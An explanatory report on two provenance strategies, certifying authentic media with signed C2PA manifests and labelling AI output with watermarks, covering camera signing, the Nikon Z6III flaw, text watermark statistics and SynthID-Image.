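# Certifying authentic content or labelling synthetic content: two provenance strategies and whether they extend to AI agents

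## The two strategies and the tools they share

The provenance of a photograph, recording or document is verifiable information about where it came from and what people or programs did to it afterwards. Generative AI has made convincing fakes easy to produce, and technology companies, newsrooms and governments have responded by supplying provenance in two ways. They certify authentic content by attaching proof of its origin, and they label synthetic content by attaching a mark that shows a machine made it. Both strategies were developed for media files. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as sending messages or making payments, raise the question of whether either strategy can also cover actions.

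Two pictures of the same event show the difference between the strategies. On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. An image of armed guards escorting him to a plane spread around the world before any official picture of him in custody existed. Journalists in the European Broadcasting Union (EBU)'s Spotlight network checked the image for SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google puts into the output of its AI tools, and found it. According to EBU Spotlight's *Dispatch*, a weekly briefing on digital investigation, they exposed the image hours before the White House released a real photograph.

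The real photograph of Maduro, handcuffed and blindfolded aboard a US warship, appeared on Donald Trump's Truth Social account. It looked doubtful because it was cropped and of such poor quality that it might have been a picture of a printout or a screen. CounterPunch's opinion piece *On Seeing the Photo of Nicolás Maduro Aboard the U.S.S. Iwo Jima* (2026) recounts that the *New York Times* had no foolproof way of telling a photograph from a generated image. The newspaper's editors printed the picture anyway, reasoning that the president's endorsement was news even if the picture turned out to be fake.

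Labelling synthetic content would mark the airfield image but not Trump's photograph. To certify authentic content, the camera, or the White House at publication, would instead sign a record of the photograph's origin, and the airfield image would carry nothing. The editors could then have checked who vouched for the photograph and whether anyone had changed it since.

Each strategy is defined by which items carry a mark and what a viewer should conclude about an item without one. Under certification, genuine items carry the mark, and an item without it is unproven. It may well be genuine, since signing is optional and many ordinary devices don't sign content. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), the industry body that writes the main open standard for signed provenance, begins its answer with "Maybe" when it addresses whether to distrust media without its credentials.

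Under labelling, synthetic items carry the mark, and viewers tend to take unmarked items as genuine, even without being told to. Once people are used to seeing labels on machine-made pictures, an unlabelled picture comes to look like a photograph. Low coverage, meaning that only a small share of a class carries its mark, therefore causes different problems under the two strategies. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) points out that provenance can raise confidence in verified content even if everything else stays unverified. A labelling scheme that misses most synthetic images lacks this benefit, because each image it misses may gain credibility from having no label.

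### Hashes, signatures, manifests and watermarks

A hash is a short value that a program computes from a file. Any change to the file produces a different hash, and finding a second file with the same hash is practically impossible. A stored hash therefore shows whether the file has changed, but not who stored the hash.

A digital signature links data to a signer. The signer uses a secret key to compute the signature from the data, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key produced the signature and that the data have not changed since. A public key is only a long number, so a certificate connects it to a name. The certificate is a signed statement from a certificate authority that the key belongs to a particular company, person or product. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to recognise a bank's website.

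Anyone can set up a certificate authority, so a checking tool also needs a trust list of the issuers or signers whose signatures it will accept. C2PA introduced its own list with the January 2024 version of its standard. It doesn't reuse the browsers' list because it wants only trusted parties to issue credentials for content (C2PA, 2025).

A manifest combines these parts into a signed record of a file's origin and edits, which travels with the file or is stored on a server. The public name for a C2PA manifest is a Content Credential. It contains assertions, which are statements about the file; a claim, which gathers the assertions; and a signature over the claim. Two assertions are compulsory. One lists actions, such as "created" or "edited", and the other, called the hard binding, contains a hash of the content.

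To check a manifest, a program recomputes the hash and compares it with the hard binding, verifies the signature, and follows the signer's certificate back to an issuer on the trust list. A mismatch in the hash means that someone has changed the file since the signing. If the issuer is not on the list, the file may be intact, but the checker has no reason to believe the signer's name. *AMP* (England, Malvar and colleagues, 2020), an early Microsoft design for authenticating news media, makes the same distinction between integrity, which an unbroken signature demonstrates, and provenance, which also requires a signer whom the viewer knows and trusts.

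A watermark is a signal embedded in the content itself. An encoder alters the pixels or sound too slightly for people to notice, and a matching detector reads the signal back, often even after someone has altered the file. A watermark can hold very little data, typically an identifier, and detection is probabilistic. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) describes how generative AI can embed the watermark while producing the content, whereas older methods add it to a finished file.

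Fingerprinting adds nothing to the content. A program computes a short code from the picture or sound and looks for a match in a database. Unlike the strict hash in a manifest, this code should stay the same when someone resizes or recompresses the file. Because of that tolerance, two different pictures can share a code. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study of all these methods, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) recommend that a person review possible matches.

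### One set of techniques for both strategies

Either strategy can use signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints. Young and colleagues treat all three as applicable to camera recordings, fully synthetic media and mixtures of the two. The strategies differ in who applies a technique and to what.

| Technique | Certifying the authentic | Labelling the synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | A camera or publisher signs a record of capture and edits | An image generator signs a record that names a generative model as the source |
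| Watermark | An identifier in a news video leads back to the publisher's manifest | A signal shows that a company's AI tool made or altered the image |
| Visible mark | A badge appears beside a photograph whose manifest passes the check | A caption or logo on the image tells viewers that it is AI-generated |
| Fingerprint | A stray copy of a photograph matches the publisher's stored manifest | A stray copy of a generated image matches the generator's stored manifest |

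The AMP design already included a watermark for genuine news footage, although people most readily associate watermarks with AI labels. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* describes the current form of the idea, in which the watermark contains a short identifier and indicates where to retrieve the manifest, and a fingerprint is another way to find it.

C2PA manifests serve both strategies through a single field. Every standard manifest must state how the file was created or that someone opened an existing file, and the `digitalSourceType` field gives the kind of origin. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026) sets out the values for AI. A picture made entirely by a generative model gets `trainedAlgorithmicMedia`. A photograph retouched or extended with such a model can get `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia`,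 and the manifest can also mark the regions the model changed. When a person edits a generated image by hand, the editing software adds an action with the value `humanEdits`.

The format, the signature and the trust list are the same in all these cases, so a viewer cannot tell whether a picture is genuine just because it has a Content Credential. Someone who takes the credential's icon for a seal of authenticity will mistake a correctly labelled generated image for a genuine one. To tell them apart, the viewer has to open the record, or the platform has to show the relevant part of it.

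In *AI Watermarking*, a study of American and European policy documents, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) note that public discussion sometimes uses the term "AI watermarking" for watermarks, metadata tags and detection software alike. A law about "watermarking" may therefore concern an invisible signal, a signed record or a visible notice, and these fail in different ways.

### Provenance, detection, truth and accountability

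Provenance depends on someone having recorded or marked something when the content was produced. After-the-fact detection works without that cooperation, because a person or a trained classifier examines the finished item and infers from its traces whether a machine made it. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) distinguishes detection, which concerns whether AI may have been used, from content authenticity, which concerns whether provenance metadata can be verified.

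The Spotlight journalists used both provenance and detection on the airfield image. Reading the SynthID watermark was a provenance check because Google's software had put the signal there, although Google calls the tool a detector. Noticing the non-standard landing gear and the gibberish on the guards' uniform patches was detection. Better generators will stop making such errors, which is why, in 2020, England and colleagues called detection "destined to fail" in the long run.

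Young and colleagues are less dismissive of detection. They estimate that Microsoft's own detectors are about 95% accurate on images and videos from known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. Off-the-shelf image detectors do much worse, with precision below 70% on difficult test sets, and some detectors have caught fewer than 30% of deepfakes under deliberate attack. Young and colleagues also describe a paradox in which people trust a good detector more, so its remaining mistakes do more harm. Detection is still useful because people who use open-source models maliciously will not mark their output.

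Detection can also be used to certify authentic images. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) proposes testing whether a generator can recreate an image. Generators reproduce generated images more faithfully than they reproduce camera images, so a poor reproduction is evidence that the image is genuine. This method needs no signature, but its result is a statistical inference and does not identify the image's source.

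"Authentic" has several meanings in this literature. In C2PA's usage, facts are authentic if a checker can cryptographically verify that they haven't been tampered with, so a generated image with an intact manifest can count as authentic. Microsoft's glossary uses "authentic media" only for what a camera or microphone has captured from real life, and the phrase "certifying the authentic" uses the word in this sense.

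Neither sense guarantees that content is true. A photographer can stage a scene or attach a false caption to a validly signed picture. *Content Credentials* (2025), a guide by the US National Security Agency and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, likewise warns that the metadata amount to claims by an entity whose signature can be verified. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), on evidence before the International Criminal Court, adds that a credential cannot prove that the capturing device was trustworthy or that the item gives the whole context.

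A signed claim does identify someone who can be held to it. Accountability here means being able to trace a thing or an act to someone who can be made to answer for it. The *Times* editors relied on a rough version of this when they printed Trump's photograph. They could not authenticate the picture, but they knew who had put it forward, and he would be embarrassed if it was false. A correct label can still leave an image's author unknown. The watermark in the airfield image, for example, led fact-checkers to Google's software but not to the person who had used it.

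### How C2PA acquired two purposes

Certification came first. Around 2011, the human rights organisation WITNESS and the Guardian Project's software developers began building tools for trustworthy image capture, because people were dismissing real footage from Syria and elsewhere as fake. In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) recalls that he and his colleagues at WITNESS argued for a "Proof Mode" on every camera. They talked to major technology companies, including Apple in about 2016, but were too early.

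In AMP, a 2020 system from Microsoft's researchers, a news organisation signed a manifest for each item and registered it in a shared ledger and a database. A browser could find the manifest and display a sign that it had passed the check, even if the video had reached the viewer without its manifest. Microsoft and the BBC pursued the same aim in Project Origin, while Adobe led the Content Authenticity Initiative. According to the NSA's guide, C2PA formed in 2021 to unify the two efforts. Its specification gave creators and editors an optional way to disclose who had made or changed an item, and how.

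The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the spread of image generators shifted attention to synthetic content. Fábrega and colleagues collected 43 bills and laws on the transparency of AI content from January 2022 to the start of January 2025, most of them American; seven had become law. In 2023 seven AI companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, committed to provenance or watermarking for AI-generated audio and images. Google introduced SynthID that year. OpenAI later began attaching Content Credentials to its generated images, so a standard that grew partly out of efforts to protect news reports now also carried AI labels. A C2PA (2024) presentation listed better identification of "various uses of AI" as an improvement to the standard. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) describes a similar shift in European policy, from labels as simple notices to users towards labels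 as part of a provenance infrastructure.

In January 2026 Young and colleagues argued that a priority "must be certifying reality itself." They expect synthetic media to outgrow authentic media and most content to become a mixture of the two, and they predict that attention will shift back from spotting AI output to validating what is real. Microsoft co-founded C2PA and has an interest in its success, but the study still supports labelling. It recommends that generative AI providers combine signed provenance with watermarks, and that organisations explore provenance for their own authentic photographs, transcripts and documents.

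Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, went further at about the same time. He expects platforms to get worse at identifying AI content as that content improves, and Engadget's *Instagram chief* quotes him as saying it will be "more practical to fingerprint real media than fake media." By fingerprinting he meant signatures that cameras apply at capture, not a search for matching codes in a database. In September 2026 Apple announced such signing for the iPhone 18 Pro. The following month, Government Communications' *Content Credentials* reported the British government's trial of Content Credentials on some of its own communications.

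## Proving that a recording came from a camera

Suppose a news photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports Content Credentials. The camera turns the sensor readings into an image file and signs the file before the photographer has access to it. The picture then passes through a newsroom to a reader, who wants to know whether the street really flooded. The camera's signature provides only part of the evidence the reader needs.

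### From the sensor to the reader

The camera needs a secret key to sign anything. In a prototype that Stanford's Starling Lab built with Canon and Reuters, each camera had its own key, programmed at the factory. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* explains that the key sits in a secure enclave, a protected part of the hardware, so that nobody can copy it and sign files on a computer. Sony similarly stores its keys in the camera's chipset, according to its *Camera Authenticity Solution*.

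When the photographer presses the shutter, the camera assembles the manifest. In the example in C2PA's technical specification, its assertions contain information about the camera, along with a thumbnail and hashes of the photograph. The camera signs the manifest and embeds it in the JPEG file.

The hash in the Canon prototype covered the EXIF data as well as the pixels. EXIF data are the date, settings and other details that cameras commonly write into their files, and anyone can edit them unless a signature protects them. Young and colleagues give the example of an attacker who changes the date on a genuine photograph to make a current event look like an old one.

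A camera's certificate eventually expires, and its issuer can revoke it earlier if something goes wrong. A checker therefore needs to know when the camera signed the picture, and the camera's own clock is weak evidence if the owner can set it. A time-stamping authority can provide a signed statement of the time instead. C2PA keeps a separate trust list for the issuers that certify these authorities. With a trusted time-stamp, a checker can establish years later that the camera signed the picture while its certificate was still valid.

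The time-stamp shows only that the signed picture existed by that time. Sony's desktop software, for example, lets photographers add one after the shoot, so the picture may have been signed a week earlier. Sony's cameras also attach a time from a server, which the photographer cannot alter.

When a newsroom editor crops and brightens the picture, the file no longer matches the camera's hash. Editing software that supports the standard therefore keeps the camera's manifest and adds a new one with a new hash, a list of the edits and another signature. In the Canon and Reuters prototype, the newsroom's content system recorded each caption change or Photoshop adjustment as a new manifest entry and anchored it to a public ledger.

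A checker can compare the published picture only with the hash in the last manifest. For earlier steps, the reader has to rely on the editing software's signed statement that it started from the camera's file and made only the changes it lists. If the record still contains the camera's thumbnail, the reader can roughly compare it with the published picture by eye.

Finally, the reader uploads the picture to a checking site. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) calls an intact credential "valid", and "trusted" if the signer is also on C2PA's trust list. A genuine photograph's credential can be valid without being trusted. Sony gives photographers a free default certificate that produces signatures in the C2PA format, but warns that it doesn't guarantee their validity. To get that guarantee, the photographer needs a certificate that meets the trust list's requirements.

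### What a valid signature proves

If the picture comes straight from the camera and the result is "trusted", the reader knows that a key issued to this kind of device signed these exact bytes. With a time-stamp, the reader also knows that they were signed no later than the stamped time.

The reader needs several further premises to conclude that the scene happened:

- Only the camera's own, unmodified software can use the key.
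- That software signs only what the camera's sensor has just recorded.
- The sensor recorded the scene itself and not a picture of it.
- Neither the camera's processing nor later editing changed anything that matters.
- Nobody staged the scene, and the caption describes it correctly.

Any of these can be false even when the signature check succeeds. Better hardware and software can support most of them, but a camera cannot verify the caption or determine why people are standing in front of it.

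### Photographs of screens

The easiest way to get a camera's signature onto a synthetic image is to photograph the image on a good monitor. The camera works as intended, and its record of the capture is accurate. Sony acknowledges that a digital signature alone cannot distinguish a real subject from a picture on a high-definition monitor.

Sony's remedy is to record depth. According to Digital Camera World, the depth data come from the autofocus system, which some Sony cameras already use to show videographers what is in focus. The sensor captures the picture and the depth data along the same light path, which should make it hard to combine the picture on a screen with the depth of another object. Sony's software can then check whether the subject was three-dimensional or flat.

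The depth check is separate from the C2PA signature, and an ordinary C2PA checker doesn't perform it. News organisations get it through Sony's paid validation site. Since 2 December 2026, individual photographers with a licence have also been able to publish the result as a web report. A reader with only the file and an ordinary C2PA checker would see the same positive result for a photograph of a flooded street and a photograph of a monitor showing a flooded street.

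The check may also be inconclusive in some conditions, according to Stout in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*. Sony extended it to video in March 2026, but with exclusions, including 8K and slow-motion footage, according to RedShark News' *Sony expands Camera Authenticity to video to fight deepfakes*. Depth verification doesn't work on the PXW-Z300, a camcorder billed at launch as the first authenticity-ready camera for video.

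Even a correct depth reading can't settle whether a photograph is deceptive. A flat result could come from a genuine photograph of a poster or a leaked document. A three-dimensional result rules out a plain photograph of a screen, but not a photograph of a scale model or a film set.

### Phones that retouch and newsrooms that crop

Phones use a good deal of software to produce a photograph. AI-enabled photo applications may touch up a picture automatically, and Young and colleagues point out that the user may not realise it. If the phone signs the finished file, the signature covers the software's output, which may differ from what the sensor recorded.

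C2PA's specification separates editorial changes, which alter the meaning or intent of the content, from non-editorial ones such as scaling and re-encoding. Software can record that it sharpened a face, but whether the sharpening changed the meaning depends on what someone uses the picture for. A sharper face may be harmless in a holiday snapshot but decisive in identifying a suspect. Young and colleagues expect cosmetic and editorial changes to remain difficult to tell apart as AI enhancement is applied to most media.

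A phone maker must therefore decide which automatic edits to disclose. If the manifest leaves out automatic touch-ups, a retouched photograph will appear unedited. If it lists every one, a large share of ordinary phone pictures will carry a notice of AI editing, and readers will learn little from it. Young and colleagues recommend that verification sites show where in the picture the edits occurred and, when possible, a thumbnail of the earlier version. This works better for edits made after capture than for processing inside the phone, which may not save an earlier version.

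Newsroom editing raises fewer problems of this kind because a person decides on each change and professional norms govern the work. Picture editors routinely crop, adjust exposure and colour, and add captions and credits. Starling Lab regards these steps as permissible, and its prototype recorded them so that readers could tell them from tampering. A crop can still remove someone whose presence would change how readers understand the scene. The manifest can show that somebody cropped the picture, but an editor or reader has to judge whether the crop misleads.

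For still images, Sony's validation site helps newsroom editors decide whether processing stayed within acceptable limits. It can locate modified and composite areas and measure changes in brightness and the extent of a crop. It analyses the picture itself and doesn't rely only on what the editing software reported.

The signed record is also easy to interrupt. When Nikon launched its signing service in 2025, neither its cameras' built-in editing tools nor its desktop and mobile apps could add entries to the record. Photographers who wanted to preserve the record while editing had to use other software.

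### Staged scenes

A camera will sign a photograph of an actor lying in fake blood. The depth check will pass because the actor is a real, three-dimensional subject, and an honest newsroom may have nothing to edit. Sony tells its customers that its reports verify how a photo was made, not whether claims about what it shows are true. Stout remarks that people can still make fakes, but now have to stage them in front of the camera.

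Having to stage a scene still constrains forgers. An image generator can produce a false picture of a flooded street in seconds, but staging the flood for a camera would take far more work. The constraint is weak for small scenes, such as a document on a desk or two people shaking hands. It also does little against genuine pictures with false captions, which require no staging. A reliable capture time helps when someone presents an old photograph as news, which is a common form of false captioning.

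### The Nikon Z6 III

In 2025 a Nikon camera signed an image that no sensor had recorded. On 27 August Nikon (2025) released firmware for the Z6III, a mirrorless camera, and introduced the Nikon Authenticity Service with it. Photographers in selected countries could register with Nikon's cloud service, apply to take part and load a signing certificate onto the camera. Nikon described the function as a beta.

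Adam Horshack, a photographer, found a serious flaw in the Nikon Z6III's C2PA signing within about a week. The camera's multiple-exposure mode combines several raw images into one picture. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (4 September 2025) reported that the Z6III would sign the result even if one of those images came from a camera without C2PA support. Horshack's first demonstration used a photograph of a screenshot.

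Nikon confirmed the problem the same day and suspended the service. In its public notice, which appeared in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) on 5 September, the company mentioned only "an issue" and promised an update after correcting it.

Over the following weeks, Horshack showed that the flaw was worse than it first seemed. He used AI to generate a picture of a pug flying an airliner, converted it into Nikon's raw format and got his Z6III to sign it through the multiple-exposure mode. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the signed image was an exact digital copy of the generated one rather than a photograph of a screen.

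The camera used a genuine certificate to sign a correct hash of the file, so Horshack did not need to break the cryptography or extract the key. The assumption that the camera signs only what its own sensor has just recorded was false, and a reader could not have discovered this from the manifest.

In mid-September Nikon emailed the service's users to say that it would invalidate every certificate issued between the launch and the suspension, and that the credentials on their images "are no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance." Photographers who had used the service honestly lost their proof too. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* called the revocation a setback for a feature that Nikon had presented as a key step against misinformation. Nikon probably could not have spared the genuine pictures,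 because the flaw had existed since the service began and even a trustworthy time-stamp could not have separated them from forgeries.

The revocation didn't take full effect immediately. A camera that already had a certificate could go on signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud, which then removed the certificate. Nikon also couldn't fix a problem with the checking tools. C2PA's software could look up whether an issuer had revoked a certificate, but in September 2025 the available tools didn't do this by default, so they still accepted the signed pug image. When Horshack forced the check, his images correctly failed it. He asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source checking program, to run the check by default.

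heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* concluded that a final solution would probably require new firmware. Nikon had promised to announce when the service would resume. In August 2026 Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026) noted that it was still disabled, and on 2 December Stout reported that it had yet to return.

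### Why Microsoft distrusts offline devices

Young and colleagues call a result "high-confidence" only if it verifies claims about an item's origin and changes with certainty, under defined conditions. They hold that a conventional offline device, such as a camera without connectivity or secure hardware, cannot support such a result, and they base this on who controls the machine that signs.

In a data centre, professional administrators run the program that assembles the manifest and the service that signs it. Young and colleagues consider these administrators the most important layer of protection, because they want the service to work properly and can be trusted to run it. On a personal computer, the administrator is usually the owner, who may also be the forger. Most operating systems let the owner replace or modify any program, including the one that assembles the manifest.

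Protecting the key is not enough. Many computers have hardware that stops anyone from copying a key, but they offer little protection against an unauthorised program using that hardware to sign something. The owner can therefore use the hardware to sign a false manifest. The hash will match, and the signer will be on the trust list. A checker can correctly report that nobody has changed the file since it was signed, even though the manifest was false from the start.

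A stronger design also protects the program that generates the claim by running it in an isolated part of the device. The designers still have to secure the path by which data reach that program, or the isolated part will sign whatever it receives. Nikon had this kind of flaw, because the false image entered through a normal camera function. Young and colleagues say that developers would have to redesign most applications to secure a PC fully, and might also need protected channels from the sensors and a ban on user-written assertions.

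Phones are better equipped to prove that a recording came from a camera. Android and iOS can detect whether someone has removed the system's built-in restrictions, and they protect an application from other applications and from the phone's owner. They can also issue a cryptographic report that the expected signing program is running without interference. Among dedicated cameras, Young and colleagues distinguish simple point-and-shoot models from high-end cameras of the kind news organisations use, which may contain secure chips.

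Labelling synthetic images has an advantage over certifying photographs when a company offers its image generator online. The company can create and sign the picture in the same data centre, so it knows how the picture was made. A camera has to be at the scene, usually in the hands of the person whose honesty is in question. Sending the photograph to a secure server for signing doesn't solve this problem, because the server receives only a file and must rely on the device to establish where it came from. Labelling loses this advantage when people run generators on their own computers, which Young and colleagues expect to become more common.

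Microsoft's confidence in data-centre administrators suits its business of selling cloud services. But Young and colleagues still see a role for cameras that sign recordings. They note that secure online services will be neither available nor desirable in many high-risk situations, and they want secure capture to be widely accessible where internet access is intermittent. They worry that poorly protected devices will produce false manifests that look as trustworthy as genuine ones, which would damage the reputation of all manifests.

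### Security levels and the conformance programme

C2PA responds by inspecting products and recording the strength of their protection in the certificates. Its conformance programme, launched on 4 June 2025, covers products that create or check Content Credentials, as well as the certificate authorities. By mid-May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed.

A company that makes a signing product must describe its security architecture, including how it generates and stores keys and how it guards against misuse. Each product then has a maximum assurance level of 1 or 2, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*. The level indicates how confident a checker can be that the product's signed claims reflect its intended behaviour. SSL.com, which sells certificates, says in *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program* that level 2 requires stricter controls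 than level 1, including hardware-backed ones. Google's Pixel 10 phone was the first device to reach level 2, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*.

The certificate authority records the level in the certificate, where checking software can read it. An individual device may receive a lower level than the product's maximum. C2PA can therefore admit a weakly protected device without presenting its signature as equal to that of a phone with strong hardware protection. For this reason, Young and colleagues recommend that makers of offline devices use version 2.3 or later of the specification.

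Protecting the key in hardware guards better against an owner who tampers with the device than against mistakes by the manufacturer. It would not by itself have stopped the Z6III from signing the pug image, because the authorised camera made the signature. To catch the flaw, an inspector would have had to check what every shooting mode passes to the signing program. The programme's rules on revocation and on checking products are more relevant to the aftermath, since Nikon's revocation could work only if the tools checked for it.

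Readers may never learn a certificate's level. In January 2026 Young and colleagues wrote that there was not yet any guidance on how to display the levels, and they feared that some platforms might show them while others might hide low-level manifests altogether. The results described in C2PA's July 2026 guidance don't depend on the level, so a credential can count as "trusted" whether its certificate is level 1 or level 2.

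## Marking what a machine made

Suppose the picture of the flooded street came from an online image generator, not a camera. The company that runs the generator knows this and can tell others by attaching a signed declaration to the file, embedding a watermark in the picture, or putting a visible label on it.

The signed declaration is a C2PA manifest with the company's signature in place of the camera's. According to OpenAI's *C2PA in ChatGPT Images*, the manifest can include which tool created the file and when. A screenshot copies the pixels but not the manifest.

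A watermark can survive a screenshot because it is in the pixels. OpenAI now uses both Content Credentials and a watermark, Google's SynthID, on its images. It added SynthID in May 2026 and extended it to audio in July, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

People can read a visible label without software, but no cryptographic key protects it, so anyone can crop it out or type "AI-generated" across a real photograph. Bonk (2026), in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*, reported that Google would let users remove the visible mark but that the invisible SynthID watermark would remain. Platforms also add their own labels after reading a declaration or a watermark, and these labels can be wrong if the platform misinterprets either one.

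Text can be marked in fewer ways than image files, because a paragraph copied from a chat window has no file to hold a manifest. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes Content Credentials for image files and a watermark for text.

### A watermark made of word choices

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) changes the draw:

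1. The software combines the previous token with a secret key to produce a number.
2. It uses that number to split the vocabulary into a "green" list, which contains a share γ of all tokens, and a "red" list with the rest.
3. It raises the probabilities of the green tokens and then draws one.
4. It makes new lists for the next token and repeats the process.

A token that is green in one place may be red in another, so no single token becomes suspiciously common. To check a passage, a detector with the key rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens, without needing the model or the user's prompt.

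Someone who writes without the key has no way to favour green tokens. On average, a share γ of their tokens will be green by chance. In a passage of T tokens, the detector therefore expects γT green ones, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1−γ)). If it counts g green tokens, it computes how many standard deviations the count lies above the expected number:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

With γ = 0.5, an unwatermarked passage of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, would contain 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If the detector counts 130, then z = 30/7.1, or about 4.2. A passage without the watermark would score this high roughly once in 100,000 times.

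The calculation treats each token as a separate coin toss. A passage that repeats one phrase many times breaks this assumption, because the same tokens in the same order produce the same lists. A detector can avoid the problem by counting each repeated sequence only once.

Favouring green tokens also changes the model's probabilities. Favouring them more strongly makes the mark easier to detect but makes the model choose worse words more often. Anthropic avoids this trade-off with a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. This version leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and uses the key and the last few words, instead of a random number generator, to draw the next word. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) traces this idea to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

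Anthropic compares watermarking text to a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves are as varied as they would be with a die, but someone who knows pi can recognise their source from the record of the game. According to CEPA, a policy institute, Google tested SynthID-Text on almost 20 million responses from its Gemini model, and users rated the marked answers as highly as the unmarked ones.

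### Why short texts and code carry weak marks

The test needs a passage long enough for the surplus of green tokens to stand out from chance. If 65% of the tokens are green, as in the example, 100 tokens give a z of 3, which about one unmarked passage in 700 would reach. With 400 tokens, z is 6, which about one in a billion would reach. z rises with length because the surplus grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while the standard deviation grows only with its square root.

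OpenAI's results for its own text watermark, textGrain, show the same effect. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. OpenAI set the detector to flag 1% of unmarked passages. Detection rates for mathematics were "substantially lower".

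Watermarking works less well on mathematics because the model has less freedom to choose its words. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and…", where the watermark can determine whether the next word is "overcast" or "grey". After "2 + 2 =", there is only one right answer, so the watermark can't influence the choice.

Entropy measures this freedom. For a set of possible next tokens with probabilities p, it is −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. Two equally likely tokens give 1 bit. If one token has a 99% probability and the other 1%, the entropy is only 0.08 bits, and the software can rarely pick the second without making the text worse.

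The earlier count of 130 green tokens could have come from a passage in which the model had a choice at half of the 200 positions. If it chose green at 80% of those, it produced 80 green tokens there and about 50 more by chance at the other 100 positions. If the model instead writes 200 tokens of computer code and has a choice at only 40 positions, the expected count falls to 112, with 32 from those positions and 80 from the rest. That lowers z to 1.7, which unmarked text reaches about once in 22 times. The code would have to be about 1,250 tokens long to reach the same z as the earlier passage.

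Real code varies, and a model can word comments freely. But a better detector can't create choices the model didn't have. If only one answer is acceptable, the provider must either leave it unmarked or give a worse answer.

Proofreading leaves a weak mark for the same reason. If Claude corrects only the grammar and punctuation of a person's essay, only those few corrections can carry the watermark. A translation by Claude is fully marked because Claude chooses every word.

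### What the probability means

*From Forensics to Ecosystems* explains that the detector calculates how likely a passage like the one being checked would be if nobody had watermarked it. A result of one in 100,000 therefore doesn't mean there is one chance in 100,000 that a person wrote the passage. To judge a particular passage, you also need to know how common watermarked passages are among those being checked.

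Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 short essays with a detector that finds 80% of marked texts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If 100 essays are marked, it will correctly flag about 80 and wrongly flag about 9. If only 10 are marked, it will correctly flag about 8 and wrongly flag about 10, so most of the students it flags will be wrongly accused. The teacher can require a higher z-score before flagging an essay, but the detector will then miss more of the marked ones.

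Most teachers and other ordinary readers cannot run this check yet, so the text watermarks are of little direct use to them. OpenAI opened its text detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations in October 2026, citing the risk of missed marks and false positives. Anthropic promised a detection service in August, but Stellman (2026) wrote in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* on 20 November that most people still couldn't test for Claude's mark.

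### SynthID for images

An image has far more room for a hidden signal than a paragraph, because small changes to many pixels don't alter what the picture shows. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind marks images this way. One neural network, the encoder, adds the mark, and another, the decoder, scores how likely a picture is to contain it.

The developers train the two networks together. The encoder marks a picture, a program crops, compresses or otherwise alters it, and the decoder has to recognise the mark in what is left. The decoder also sees altered pictures without a mark, so that it doesn't simply learn to recognise the alterations. In symbols, training looks for the encoder f and decoder g that minimise the average of

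ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is a picture, τ is a random alteration, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, where +1 means "marked" and −1 means "unmarked". The condition on the right keeps the visible difference d between the original and the marked picture below a limit ε.

SynthID-Image adds its watermark after the generator has finished. Google could instead have built a watermark into the generation process, which need not reduce picture quality. But Google runs many image models and keeps replacing them, and a separate watermark for each would require many detectors. An encoder that works on any finished picture avoids this, but it alters every picture slightly and takes extra time, which the developers try to keep below 10% of the generation time.

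The developers wanted the mark to be invisible, to survive everyday editing and to carry extra information. These goals conflict because a more visible mark is easier to detect and can hold more information. Automatic measures of picture quality miss obvious flaws, so Gowal and colleagues relied on people to judge invisibility. During development, team members tried to pick out the marked version from a side-by-side pair, and the team aimed for a success rate within ten percentage points of guessing. Outside raters saw one picture at a time and looked for visible flaws.

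Plain logos, pixel art and black-and-white pictures were difficult to mark because they have little texture in which to hide a signal. The developers can choose not to mark nearly uniform pictures.

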